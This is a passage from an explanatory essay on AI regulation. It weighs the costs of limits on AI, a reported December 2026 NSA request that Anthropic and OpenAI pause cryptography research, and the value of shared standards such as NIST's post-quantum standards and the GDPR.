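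The third constraint is that people would lose something they value. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without their citizens noticing much difference. Koonin argues that limits on AI would mean worse cancer diagnosis, slower drug development and lower crop yields, and that doctors, farmers and eventually patients would turn against any government that kept the limits.

One reply is that rules for the few most capable models would not affect most of these uses, since a hospital could keep its existing diagnostic software. Slower development would also delay many benefits rather than destroy them, but a patient may die before a new treatment arrives. Whether the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei hopes for justifies delaying cures by as long depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which neither he nor Koonin can measure.

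None of the three constraints rules out imposing duties on domestic developers. Koonin sees merit in examiners like those who supervise banks, who could inspect a company in confidence and make it fix problems before they became public crises. He warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater", and that an AI company, unlike a bank, could move abroad to escape its supervisors. But a company that moved would probably still want American customers, and Congress could require it to follow the rules in order to serve them.

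### The dispute over cryptography research

A government can try to slow AI research without passing a regulation, as a dispute over cryptography showed in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported their findings to the US government.

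Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had asked both companies to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

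The joint statement announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, and they will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They also plan to move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, because engineers can replace a weak code only after someone discovers the weakness. She wants researchers to disclose their findings carefully, but thinks nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

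Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her, since a third could do the same. A pause might still be useful if it gave engineers a few extra months to replace the old codes before anyone worked out a complete attack. But it would also delay finding out which codes most urgently need replacing, so in this case slowing AI research would slow safety work. By continuing the research and keeping their methods secret, the companies can warn defenders without giving attackers instructions, unless someone steals the results.

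VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials handled the cryptography findings. Secrecy makes sense for a weakness in the internet's cryptography. However, as with the Fable 5 order, companies have no published standard to meet, and a private request may leave them no formal decision to challenge in court. Outsiders also can't tell how much harm the delays do, and a count of the effects of American AI laws alone would leave them out.

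### Trust and shared standards

Rules can also make useful work easier, a possibility Peltzman himself considered. If doctors cannot tell good new drugs from bad ones, they may avoid them all, and tests paid for by the manufacturer may not reassure them. Certification by a public agency could then increase demand by more than the cost of compliance. That would lead companies to introduce more drugs, but they actually introduced far fewer.

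Average sales or use per product can rise after regulation even if people don't trust the products more. When every product costs more to develop, companies launch only those they expect to sell well, which raises the average. Janßen and colleagues give this explanation for their finding that apps launched after the GDPR had more users each. It could also explain why, as Grabowski and colleagues report, average annual sales of a new drug in its first three years rose from about $1.7 million for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–71.

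Compulsory independent checks might lead customers to adopt AI more quickly, but the laws are too new to have produced good evidence. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly similar hospitals adopt AI with and without such a rule.

The case for shared standards is stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI can start replacing vulnerable cryptography now because NIST has already published standards based on different mathematics. Without them, each company would have to choose its own replacement and hope it worked with everyone else's systems. A shared law can help in a similar way. One purpose of the GDPR was to harmonise privacy law across the EU, which spares developers from studying different rules in each country.

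Standards help most when they are ready before the legal deadline. The EU's standards for high-risk AI were not ready in time. In cryptography, NIST published the main standards in 2024, so companies already knew what to install when the government urged them to hurry in December 2026.
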